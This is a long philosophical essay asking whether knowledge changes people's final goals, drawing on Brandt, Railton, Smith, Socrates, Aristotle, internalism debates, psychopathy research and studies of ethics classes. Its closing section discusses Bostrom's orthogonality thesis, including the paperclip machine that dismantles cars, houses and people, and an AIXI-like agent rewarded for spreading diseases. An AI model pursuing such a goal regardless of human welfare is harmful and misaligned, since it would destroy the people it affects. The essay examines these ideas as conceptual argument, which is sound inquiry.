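The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to turn the claim that learning facts can change desires into a test of rationality. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed that people put their desires through "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, with nobody there to persuade or praise them. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive this process.

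Suppose a man who went hungry as a child can't bear to have fewer than two hundred tins of food in his cellar. He no longer wants them to eat, but for their own sake. Every time he passes the grocer's, he pictures the full cellar, his salary and the shop's opening hours. Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning, in which people pick up desires by association and lose them when the association stops holding. If the man's craving fades as he repeats this exercise, Brandt's test counts it as irrational. The test therefore applies to final goals as well as instrumental ones.

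Allan Gibbard, another American philosopher, objected that picturing facts vividly can also remove good desires. A woman who kept picturing what happens to food in her guests' intestines might lose her wish to have dinner with them. An honest official who kept picturing what he could buy with a bribe might start to want one. Brandt could answer that the official should also picture the people who would suffer from his corruption. But which picture affects him more depends on how his mind works, and the test doesn't guarantee that he will lose cruel or greedy desires rather than good ones.

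Peter Railton's 1986 version uses an adviser instead of a treatment. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who has the same character but knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids. Railton needs two figures because a Lonnie who knew everything would no longer want some things that the real Lonnie ought to want, such as a talk with a doctor.

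Railton meant this as an account of what is good for Lonnie, and it doesn't imply that Lonnie will become nicer. A burglar's better-informed adviser might just tell him which houses are better to rob. Railton explained moral rightness separately, in terms of what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally, and he accepted that a rational person may have no reason to care about moral rightness.

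On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because his adviser would want them for him. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes James Griffin as holding the reverse view, that it is reasonable to desire only what is already good. On this view, facts could show that a final goal was mistaken, but only to someone who could tell from them what was good.

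### Can anyone know what every life is like?

These theories rest on an ideal that Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, compares to a bird's-eye view. A person with this view would see all the lives she might lead and know how each would feel from the inside. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, describes two objections that Rosati makes to this ideal.

One problem is that the adviser may care about things that mean nothing to the person she advises. Take a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if the woman has none, she may not be moved by what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would like her to.

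In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to a related argument of Rosati's by treating a person's ideals as part of what already motivates her. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her adviser's wishes do connect with something she cares about, but the reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal.

Rosati's other objection is that no adviser could compare very different lives. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because your tastes stay the same whichever you pick, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of steady obtuseness means choosing which feelings to have. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled character with which to prefer either. Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved such an adviser impossible. He adds that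 both objections apply only to theories that require *full* information, and that a theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

The case of the blunt woman matters most for whether knowledge improves goals, because it raises the question of what counts as a fact. She could know that her remarks hurt, and even predict which of them would make a friend cry, without feeling anything. Con men need this kind of knowledge. If "all the facts" also includes what it is like to be the friend, then learning them all means acquiring empathy, which often leads people to want better things. Her goals would then have changed because of a new emotional capacity as well as new information. Even empathy may not be enough, since a torturer may know quite well what his victim is feeling and want it for that reason.

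### Would everyone end up wanting the same things?

Michael Smith claimed in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that all fully rational people would come to have the same desires, whatever they had started with. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes using her imagination, not being depressed, and trying to make her desires fit together. None of these conditions mentions morality, so if Smith was right, facts and clear thinking would be enough to settle everyone's final goals.

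Tastes are an obvious problem, because no amount of thought will make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith replied that a preference can count as part of someone's circumstances. He likes beer but agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the local wine bar. So everyone could agree on what to do in each set of circumstances, if those circumstances include a person's tastes.

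Sobel argues that this works only for some preferences. He borrows Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his preference is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel *even if* he comes to want to be. For Smith's claim to be true, rational people would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all the same ideals, including personal ones. Some people want to dress fashionably even when they don't feel like it, while others wear whatever they feel like wearing.

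Smith's main evidence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement. People once disagreed bitterly about questions that are now settled, and he thinks the best explanation is that they were converging on moral truths. Sobel answers that people have often come to agree for worse reasons. Many winning arguments contained factual or logical errors, relied on religious authority, or were weak but persuasively delivered. Some were addressed to people who could not object, or who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Smith needs cases in which very different cultures came to agree *because* of the facts and good reasoning.

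The end of the Atlantic slave trade shows how hard it is to find moral agreement produced by argument alone. Campaigners published facts about conditions on the ships, and many readers changed their minds. But the British navy also seized slave ships for decades, and the captains who gave up the trade may not have been persuaded that it was wrong. Sobel's objection removes Smith's evidence that rational people would converge, but it doesn't show that they would go on disagreeing.

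Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula" is meant to show that an agent could learn more facts without changing what it finally wants. This imaginary emperor wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, has thought everything through, and has no conflicting desires. He uses whatever he learns about his victims only to hurt them more. In 2009 Sharon Street defended the possibility of a range of such people, including a man who wants only to count blades of grass and a man, invented by Derek Parfit, who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. She argued that they need not be making any mistake by their own standards.

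Some of these characters are less coherent than they look. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version of Parfit's case in which the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he regrets it. As Street had pointed out, his earlier and later selves in effect work against each other. Requiring coherence over time would rule him out, but not Caligula, who always wants other people to suffer.

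Street admits that it is uncomfortable to say that Caligula has a reason to torture people. But she points out that hardly any real person could be so single-minded, and that others would still have excellent reasons to lock him up. Real people usually want several things at once, so there are more ways for new facts to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Williams illustrates this with a bank robber who probably wants other people's love and admiration. He may well be able to reason soundly from what he wants now to a decision not to rob banks. If he wants nothing of the kind, Williams would say that he has no reason to stop, although the rest of us can still demand that he stop.

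The Caligula example shows only that knowing all the ordinary facts doesn't logically guarantee good goals, not how many people would keep goals like his if they knew more. A moral realist can also say that Caligula doesn't know that torture is wrong, but whether learning this would change what he wants is a separate dispute.

### Smith's second attempt

Thirty years later, Smith gave up his original argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls its attempt to show that anything is desirable in itself "a failure". He needed every *possible* rational person to agree in what they want, and he now thinks he had no good explanation of why they would. Agreement among all actual people would not have been enough, because it could be accidental. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, people who wanted something else might have existed instead.

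He illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are both excellent at their job and think carefully about each other's arguments. Shinger becomes a utilitarian who wants the best overall results, while Shcanlon comes to want people to keep to principles that others could accept. Each has consistent views and satisfactory grounds for rejecting the other's premises. We could say that one of them had reasoned badly only if we already knew which premises were right, but we were supposed to learn that from the agreement of rational people.

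Smith now defends a more limited claim about agreement, based on what an agent is. He thinks we can rank agents by how well they do what agents do, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. The best agents would reliably act on their reasons in any situation.

He then asks what could get in their way. An agent that doesn't care about its future might do something on Monday that leaves it unable to get what it wants on Tuesday. So a dependable agent would want to keep its abilities and not interfere with its later self. Other agents can also get in its way. If it dominated them, its success would depend on staying stronger than they are. It would be safest if every agent wanted all the others to be able to learn things and satisfy their desires, and also wanted not to interfere with them. Smith concludes that an ideal agent has both desires, so all ideal agents share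 at least these.

Caligula could accept all this and still not care. He might agree that he isn't an ideal agent in Smith's sense, just as a tapeworm researcher can agree that she would make a poor parasite. In 2006 David Enoch raised a similar objection to other theories of this kind. He asked why anyone should want to be an "agent" rather than a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but doesn't have to meet the extra requirements these theories impose. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, goes further and argues that even knowing what we ought to do leaves open what *to do*.

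Smith can answer part of this by saying that Caligula is still open to criticism whether or not he minds it. But the two desires are now part of what Smith means by an ideal agent, so his argument doesn't predict that a selfish person would acquire them by learning more facts.

### Schooling and crime

None of these philosophers tested what learning does to real people. Schooling offers a rough test, because it makes many beliefs more accurate and governments have sometimes forced people to get more of it.

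In 2004 the economists Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti published a study of schooling and crime in the United States. They relied on states having raised the school leaving age at different times, so that two boys born a few years apart in the same state might have had to stay at school for different lengths of time, whatever they were like. Simply comparing men who had left school early with men who had stayed could have misled them, because a boy who likes fighting may be more likely both to drop out and to end up in prison.

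Census records suggest that an extra year of schooling lowered a man's chance of being in prison on the day of the count by about 0.1 percentage points if he was white and 0.4 if he was black. Where average schooling was a year higher, arrests were nearly 30 per cent lower for murder and assault, about 20 per cent lower for car theft and about 6 per cent lower for burglary and larceny. Surveys in which young men reported their own crimes suggest that more educated men committed fewer, and were not just better at avoiding arrest.

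This is good evidence that schooling reduces crime, at least among boys who would otherwise have left early. But schooling may do this without improving anyone's aims. A man with a diploma earns more, so he has less need to steal and more to lose by going to prison. Lochner and Moretti thought higher wages could explain a significant part of the effect. Like the factory owner who stopped dumping solvent because of the inspectors, the educated man may be responding to incentives without having changed his aims.

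If schooling made people more honest, it should also reduce crimes that educated people are well placed to commit. In another 2004 paper, Lochner predicted that education would reduce fraud, forgery and embezzlement less than street crime, or even increase them, because schooling makes people better at committing them. Arrest records and surveys broadly supported this prediction. The amplifier claim implies the same pattern.

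The large fall in murder and assault is harder to explain this way, since few people commit assault for money. Perhaps school made these men more patient or more concerned about others. But a man with a steady job also has more to lose from a fight, and probably spends less time in places where fights start. Besides teaching facts, schools train pupils to sit still and follow rules, and give them different friends, so even if schooling did change what these men wanted, the facts they learned may not have been the reason.

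### Educated supporters of Hitler

Some people think that great intellectual ability at least protects people from the worst goals. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's claim that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and other intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. Dung describes Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception, and says most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler.

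Many of the scientists who left Nazi Germany had little choice. In April 1933 a new law removed most Jews and many political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. Albert Einstein had excellent reasons to oppose Hitler that were unrelated to his skill at physics. To find out whether great ability led scientists to oppose Hitler, we would have to look at those whom the Nazis did not threaten.

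Leading physicists in Germany were divided over Hitler. Erwin Schrödinger, who wasn't Jewish, gave up his chair in Berlin in 1933 because he detested the new government. Max von Laue stayed but defended Einstein in public. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, had come out for Hitler as early as 1924. They are clearer exceptions than Heisenberg to Aaronson's claim that open enthusiasm for Hitler was rare among the very greatest scientists. Heisenberg never joined the party, although he worked on uranium research for the government during the war. Aaronson may be right, but there were too few scientists of that rank for us to learn much from their views.

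Nazism was popular among ordinary graduates. The historian Michael Kater estimated that about 45 per cent of German doctors joined the party. By 1945 the party had roughly 8 million members, about a tenth of the population. Doctors and party members were both mostly men, so comparing doctors with other adult men would narrow the gap, though probably not close it. Many doctors may have joined to help their careers, especially as the government was driving out their Jewish colleagues and opening up their posts. Ambition doesn't explain students' support so easily, because the Nazi students' league won control of the national students' union in the summer of 1931, a year and a half before Hitler came to power.

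Much of what these people had learned was false, so we can't conclude from their example that accurate beliefs have no effect on goals. German universities taught "racial hygiene" as a science. A doctor who sincerely believed that Jews were a biological danger to his patients was in some ways like the villagers who believed in witches, and accurate beliefs about heredity might have changed what he did.

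False beliefs are a less convincing excuse for the doctors who killed psychiatric patients. In 1940 and 1941 they murdered about 70,000 people in gas chambers at six centres. The doctors there looked each patient over, mainly to choose a believable cause of death for a false certificate, and then turned on the gas. They knew what they were doing, and unlike a policeman with a list of addresses, they had met the people they were going to kill. But other doctors responded differently to the same knowledge. In August 1940 the organisers asked Gottfried Ewald, a professor of psychiatry at Göttingen, to help select patients. He had much the same training as the men who agreed, but he refused and wrote a protest.

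## Does knowing what is right make people do it?

The doctors who gassed psychiatric patients in 1940 knew what they were doing to them. Gottfried Ewald, who refused to help, knew too, and believed it was wrong. The others may have believed this and gone ahead anyway, or they may not have believed it, in which case knowing it was wrong might have stopped them. Socrates thought such knowledge would always stop people, because he believed nobody knowingly does wrong.

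### Socrates's argument

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates describes what most people think about temptation. They think a man can know what is best, be free to do it, and still do something else because pleasure or pain has overcome him. For example, he might eat a third helping of pudding although he knows it will make him ill all night. Socrates argues that this is impossible:

1. Things are good or bad for a person only because of the pleasure and pain they bring in the long run. When people call a pleasure bad, they mean that it leads to greater pain later.
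2. "Pleasant" and "good" are therefore two names for the same thing, and so are "painful" and "bad".
3. Everyone who has a choice does what he believes is best for himself overall.
4. So if a man eats the pudding, he must believe at that moment that eating it is best for him.
5. It isn't best for him, so he has made a mistake, and he didn't know what was best.

Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does what is bad. People say that a man who does what he knows is bad is overcome by pleasure. But if pleasure is the same as good, then he does what he knows is bad because he is overcome by good, which Socrates considers absurd. Socrates thinks the man accepts a large evil in return for a small good only because he misjudges their sizes. Pleasures look bigger when they are close, just as objects do, and someone skilled at measuring them would not be fooled.

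Scholars disagree about whether Plato himself accepted the first step. Wilburn (2016) thinks Plato meant to attribute it to ordinary people and to Protagoras, the teacher Socrates is questioning. The argument could still work without this step, as long as people compared their options on some single scale.

The third step matters more, because the swapped sentence sounds ridiculous only to someone who already thinks that people always do what they believe is best for themselves. Anyone who doubts this can say that the man knows exactly how bad his night will be, and that having the pudding in front of him makes him want it more without making him think eating it is a good idea.

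Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion is about what is best for oneself. A burglar may know that burglary is wrong and believe, perhaps correctly, that it benefits him. To show that nobody knowingly does wrong, Socrates also has to show that doing wrong always harms the wrongdoer. He argues for this in another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, claiming that doing an injustice is worse than suffering one, but this is hard to believe of a burglar who is never caught and feels no guilt.

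### Aristotle on weakness of will

Aristotle replies in the seventh book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates's view plainly conflicts with what we see. People do act against their better judgement, which the Greeks called *akrasia* and philosophers now usually call weakness of will.

To explain how this happens, Aristotle distinguishes having knowledge from using it. A geometer still knows geometry when he is asleep, and a drunk man can recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles without taking in what they mean. Anger and appetite can put a person in a similar state. Suppose a man knows that he shouldn't eat sweet things and that sweet things are pleasant. When he sees a cake, his appetite leads him to act on the second thought, and he eats it. He may say "I shouldn't be doing this", but without taking in what it means, like the drunk man reciting verses. Later he recovers, as a drunk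 man sobers up, and regrets eating it.

This concedes more to Socrates than it first seems to, because the man is not fully aware of what he knows when he acts against it. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin thought that real temptation is often much calmer. In 1956 he described helping himself to two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there was only one for each person. He pointed out that he could do this without losing control of himself or failing to notice what he was doing. If he is right, people sometimes act against what they know while fully aware of it.

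Aristotle compares a weak-willed person to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them. Someone who thinks it right to take every pleasure he can get is like a city that uses bad laws. Learning what is right might improve that person, but the weak-willed man already knows it. Aristotle cites a proverb: if water is choking you, what will you wash it down with? He still thinks the weak-willed man is easier to cure, because he regrets what he does, but the cure is mostly practice. At the end of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that arguments alone don't make most people good, and that they also need a decent upbringing and good laws.

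### Does a moral judgement always come with a motive?

Many modern philosophers have asked a narrower question than Socrates did, which is whether someone who judges an act to be right must feel at least some pull towards doing it. Motivational internalists say yes, and externalists say no.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes internalist views of different strengths. J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding that anyone who knew the Good would pursue it whatever else he wanted, a view that contemporary philosophers reject. On a more modest but still strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to keep a promise is at least slightly motivated to keep it, though she may want something else more. Conditional versions apply only to certain people. Michael Smith limits the claim to people who are practically rational, which leaves out someone too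 depressed to care about anything, and James Dreier to people who are psychologically normal.

Smith's main evidence for internalism is that people's motives usually change when their moral opinions change. Suppose a woman regularly protests outside an abortion clinic, and a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists can explain this easily, because on their view the motive comes with the judgement.

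Externalists think a person's motive to do what she judges right comes from something other than the judgement, such as sympathy or a wish to do the right thing. Nearly everyone has some such desire, so moral judgements nearly always move people, but someone could make one and not be moved. Externalists often illustrate this with the "amoralist", who says "this is wrong", means it, and doesn't care. An amoralist might explain clearly why it is wrong to cheat old people out of their savings, and feel no reluctance to do it.

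Internalists usually reply that such a man isn't making a moral judgement. He may be lying, or he may mean only that other people call the act wrong. A criminal uses the word this way when he tells the judge that what he did was "wrong" to get a shorter sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which people read about a man who smoked marijuana without guilt, didn't mind others smoking it, and said that it was wrong. Most of them concluded that he didn't really believe it was wrong. This suggests that many people are internalists, though they could be mistaken.

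A harder case for internalists is a woman who has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She decides she has done enough and no longer feels any pull to continue, but she still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, and she understands the word "ought" as well as ever. Some internalists now say only that a moral judgement must be connected to other judgements that do motivate, such as her own earlier ones. This version is consistent with her case, but it no longer implies that everyone who knows what is right has a motive to do it.

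The conditional versions of internalism have a related weakness. Adina Roskies, a philosopher and neuroscientist, points out that "practically rational" may just mean "motivated to do what one judges best". If it does, conditional internalism is trivially true, because it covers only people who are by definition moved by their judgements.

So internalism gives less support than it seems to for the idea that moral knowledge improves people, or very intelligent machines. If someone who isn't motivated to act doesn't count as having made a moral judgement, then teaching a cruel man what is right may not lead him to make that judgement. He might learn all the arguments and still behave as he did before.

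Internalism may also imply that moral judgements are not beliefs. If Hume is right that beliefs alone never motivate, and moral judgements always do, then moral judgements must be something more like desires. Lillehammer, in *Smith on moral fetishism*, notes that internalists can accept or reject this conclusion, whereas externalists have to treat moral judgements as beliefs. If moral judgements are like desires, then a person who comes to judge that cruelty is wrong acquires a new attitude, but no new moral belief that produces it.

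### What a good person cares about

Smith also argues against externalism by asking how an externalist could explain why a good person's motives change whenever her moral opinions do. He thinks the only explanation available to the externalist is that she has a general desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. On this account, she visits her sick friend because it is right, and would stop if she decided that it wasn't. Smith objects that good people care about their friends, justice and other people's welfare for their own sake, and that to care *only* about doing right is "a fetish or moral vice".

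If the externalist is right, moral learning never changes this woman's final goals, just as the amplifier claim predicts. She has wanted to do what is right all along, and a new moral belief only tells her what that involves. On Smith's picture, however, someone who comes to see that she ought to help strangers starts to care about the strangers themselves, so she gains a new final goal.

Externalists reply that a good person can care about other people directly and also want to do what is right. A nurse at the end of a night shift may feel nothing for a rude patient and check his drip only because she thinks she should. It would be odd to call this motive a fetish, and the patient is better off because she has it. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that a desire can at first depend on the wish to be moral and later persist without it. A man might begin visiting a lonely neighbour out of duty and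 continue because he has become fond of her. David Copp suggests that good people may be disposed to directly want whatever they judge to be right.

These replies seem to me to be missing only one thing that Smith asked for, a guarantee, and externalists never claimed to offer one.

The replies also show that externalists can reject the amplifier claim. The man who grew fond of his neighbour gained a new final goal by acting on a moral belief.

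Philosophers are almost evenly divided between internalism and externalism about moral motivation. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of the 1,429 who answered the question on this topic, 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, 39 per cent favoured externalism and 12 per cent were undecided, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*. In a separate comparison that also counts people who skipped the question or didn't know the topic well enough, support for internalism fell from 35 per cent in 2009 to 30 per cent in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 30 to 33 per cent.

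### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths are the most obvious candidates for real amoralists. Bromwich (2013) mentions them, along with depressed people, as everyday examples that externalists use. If psychopaths judge right and wrong as other people do but don't care, strong internalism is false.

In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser asked psychopaths, other offenders and healthy people of similar age and sex to judge moral dilemmas in which someone could harm one person to save several others. All three groups showed the same pattern of answers, judging the harm less acceptable when it involved direct physical contact, such as pushing a man to his death, than when it was done from a distance. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The groups were small, however, so the study could have missed a modest difference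 between them.

Later results are mixed. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists several studies that, like Cima's, found no effect of psychopathy on people's answers, and several in which psychopathic people were more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good. The paper's own study found that psychopathic traits affected what people would choose to do in a dilemma but not what they judged to be right. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a pooled analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements.

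Dilemmas of this kind are a poor test of moral knowledge, because ordinary people and philosophers disagree about the answers. The dilemmas also don't resemble the acts that usually get psychopaths into trouble. An older test uses simpler cases. Most people, including young children, think that hitting someone would be wrong even if the rules allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study by James Blair in which psychopathic patients struggled to tell these two kinds of wrong apart. Perhaps they knew what other people forbid without understanding why.

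*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. American online workers with different levels of psychopathy read a set of dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found each action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic people only misunderstood society's standards, psychopathy should have affected both sets of answers equally. The results suggested that psychopathic people differ from others both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves.

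Roskies thinks that some people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes are better examples of amoralists. They can still reason normally about moral questions but often behave badly. They also lack the usual change in sweating when they see disturbing pictures, which Roskies takes as a sign that their judgements don't motivate them. Her critics say these patients may be motivated after all, or may not fully understand the moral words they use. Unlike people injured early in life, those injured as adults rarely become violent. Their moral judgements may still restrain them a little, or they may just have good habits from before the injury.

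None of this settles whether internalism is true, since an internalist can always deny that an unmoved person has made a real moral judgement. But either way, some people can correctly say that an act is wrong, and explain why, without becoming less likely to do it, so teaching them what is right may not make them behave better.

### Do ethics professors behave better?

Most people are not psychopaths, so more moral knowledge might still improve their behaviour. Ethics professors are one test of this, because they think about right and wrong for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 of them with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked all three groups about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against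 the professors' behaviour.

The ethicists had somewhat stricter opinions, most clearly about meat. Sixty per cent of them said it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, such as beef or pork, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the other professors. But the three groups didn't differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at dinner the previous evening.

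Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors three emails that looked like questions from students. Most of the professors had said it was bad not to answer such emails, and most claimed to answer nearly all of them. The ethicists replied about as often as everyone else. Professors who thought it was worse to ignore students were no more likely to write back.

In other studies, ethicists were no better than their colleagues at returning library books or being polite at conferences, and ethicists in Germany in the 1930s were no less likely to join the Nazi party. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2016), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, conclude that ethicists' behaviour is, on average, indistinguishable from that of other professors. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019 and found much the same, except that the ethicists there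 held stricter views about eating meat and reported eating less of it.

Ethicists probably know no more than other professors about some of these matters, such as whether to return library books. Eating meat is a better test because ethicists did have different opinions about it, but the American and German results conflict. These studies are also comparisons, not experiments, so they can't show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had studied something else. Perhaps people who find it hard to be good are more likely to take up ethics. Eddy Nahmias, another philosopher, has suggested that professors may have finished changing when they were students.

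### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Students are easier to study because researchers can decide what to teach them. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half the students read an article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute film. The rest did the same with an article and film about giving to charity.

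The three researchers disagreed about what would happen. Cokelet and Singer, who is well known for his arguments against eating meat, expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, who had studied the professors, expected no detectable change.

The researchers obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made on campus, and focused on purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals. Before the class, 52 per cent of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent for students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent for those who had discussed charity. In an anonymous survey, 43 per cent of the meat group and 29 per cent of the charity group agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical.

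The class therefore seems to have cut meat purchases by about an eighth. Most of the fall came from many students eating a little less meat. Among students with enough receipts to judge, the researchers found only one who clearly gave it up after the class. The effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks.

There are several reasons for caution. The students weren't assigned fully at random, and all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Only a third of the students used them, and just 10 per cent of those bought a meal without meat, whichever topic they had discussed. With so few vouchers used, this part of the study could easily have missed a small effect.

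In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) tried again with new classes and with assistants who mostly ate meat. This time all the students discussed Rachels's article, and about half saw the film first. The researchers compared them with students who weren't taking any of the classes.

| | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
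|---|---|---|
| Article, discussion and film | 30% | 21% |
| Article and discussion only | 30% | 25% |
| Not in the classes | 31% | 30% |

These figures cover purchases of every size. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students in the classes, so the exact numbers are uncertain. When they counted only purchases of at least $4.99, the fall among students who hadn't seen the film, from 50 to 47 per cent, could have been due to chance.

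The film didn't make students more likely to think that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong. The share who thought so rose from 35 to 51 per cent among those who saw it and from 37 to 56 per cent among those who didn't. In the first experiment, students' opinions were only weakly related to what they bought (a correlation of −0.13). So students' moral judgements may have mattered less than how the class made them feel about meat, or what they thought their classmates were doing.

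The effect may also wear off. In an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College, economics students heard a talk about how meat affects the climate and their health. The share of their meals that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

### Why a small effect matters

In its strict form, the amplifier claim says that knowledge *never* changes final goals. If this is true, a class should have no effect on them at all, so even a small effect would be evidence against it. (A small effect is much weaker evidence that knowledge generally makes people's goals better. Students who had discussed Rachels's article still bought plenty of meat.)

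The Riverside students had less to gain from changing their behaviour than the factory owner who stopped dumping solvent when he heard about the inspectors. Nobody was going to fine them for buying a burger, and they didn't know that anyone would look at their receipts, so it is more likely that some of them had begun to care about the animals.

Someone who accepts the strict claim can still say that the students' final goals stayed the same. Perhaps they had always wanted animals not to suffer, and only learned in class how much suffering went into a burger. Or perhaps they wanted to fit in with classmates who seemed to disapprove of meat. The experiments can't rule this out, because Rachels's article contains facts about farms as well as a moral argument. But an explanation of this kind would have to hold for every student who changed, since the strict claim is false if even a few came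 to care about something new. The results are therefore weak evidence against the strict claim.

A better test would use students who already knew how factory farms treat animals. Half could discuss whether the animals' suffering matters morally while the rest discussed something else. If the first group then bought less meat for years, even when they ate alone, it would be much harder to argue that they had only learned a new way to get what they already wanted.

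## Could a highly intelligent machine keep a harmful goal?

Most of the Riverside students probably cared about some animals before they read Rachels's article, so the article could appeal to a concern they already had. A machine might have no such concern. Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it ran short of metal, it might take apart cars, then houses, and eventually people. Bostrom thinks such a machine could be extremely intelligent.

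### Bostrom's thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) explains the orthogonality thesis with an imaginary graph. One axis shows how intelligent an agent is and the other shows its final goal. The axes are at right angles, or "orthogonal". Bostrom claims that an agent could exist at more or less any point on the graph.

By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He thinks an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal, just as a satnav uses the same method to find the fastest route to a hospital or to a house its user wants to rob. He avoids the word "rational" because some philosophers think a fully rational agent couldn't have certain goals. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

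If Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone without the help of a desire, the thesis is easy to defend, because a machine could learn any number of facts and still lack the desire to be good. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a machine might have a desire that outweighs them, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its mind might even be so alien that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

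The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and some of these could be very unlikely, just as a fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row. Bostrom adds that it may be hard in practice to give a very intelligent machine whatever goal we choose. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, point out that even if the thesis is true, more intelligent machines could usually have better goals than less intelligent ones.

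The orthogonality thesis is therefore weaker than the amplifier claim, which is about what learning does. If nearly every machine that learned about people came to care about them, and the only exceptions were a few that someone had worked hard to make cruel, the amplifier claim would be false but the orthogonality thesis could still be true. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, criticizes people for defending the modest claim about what is possible and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile machines are likely.

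### Armstrong's narrower version

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that wanted above all to be less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a machine whose goal was so complicated that it took twenty years to check could hardly get anything done. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. He claims that for any other goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. For machines that people could actually build, he argues for a still weaker claim, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals.

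One of Armstrong's arguments starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that collects as much reward as possible. AIXI works with any reward signal, so we could reward it for curing diseases or for spreading them. No real computer could run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. But he asks us to imagine that something like AIXI designed a smaller machine to pursue its goal in our world. If it succeeded, an intelligent machine with that goal could really exist.

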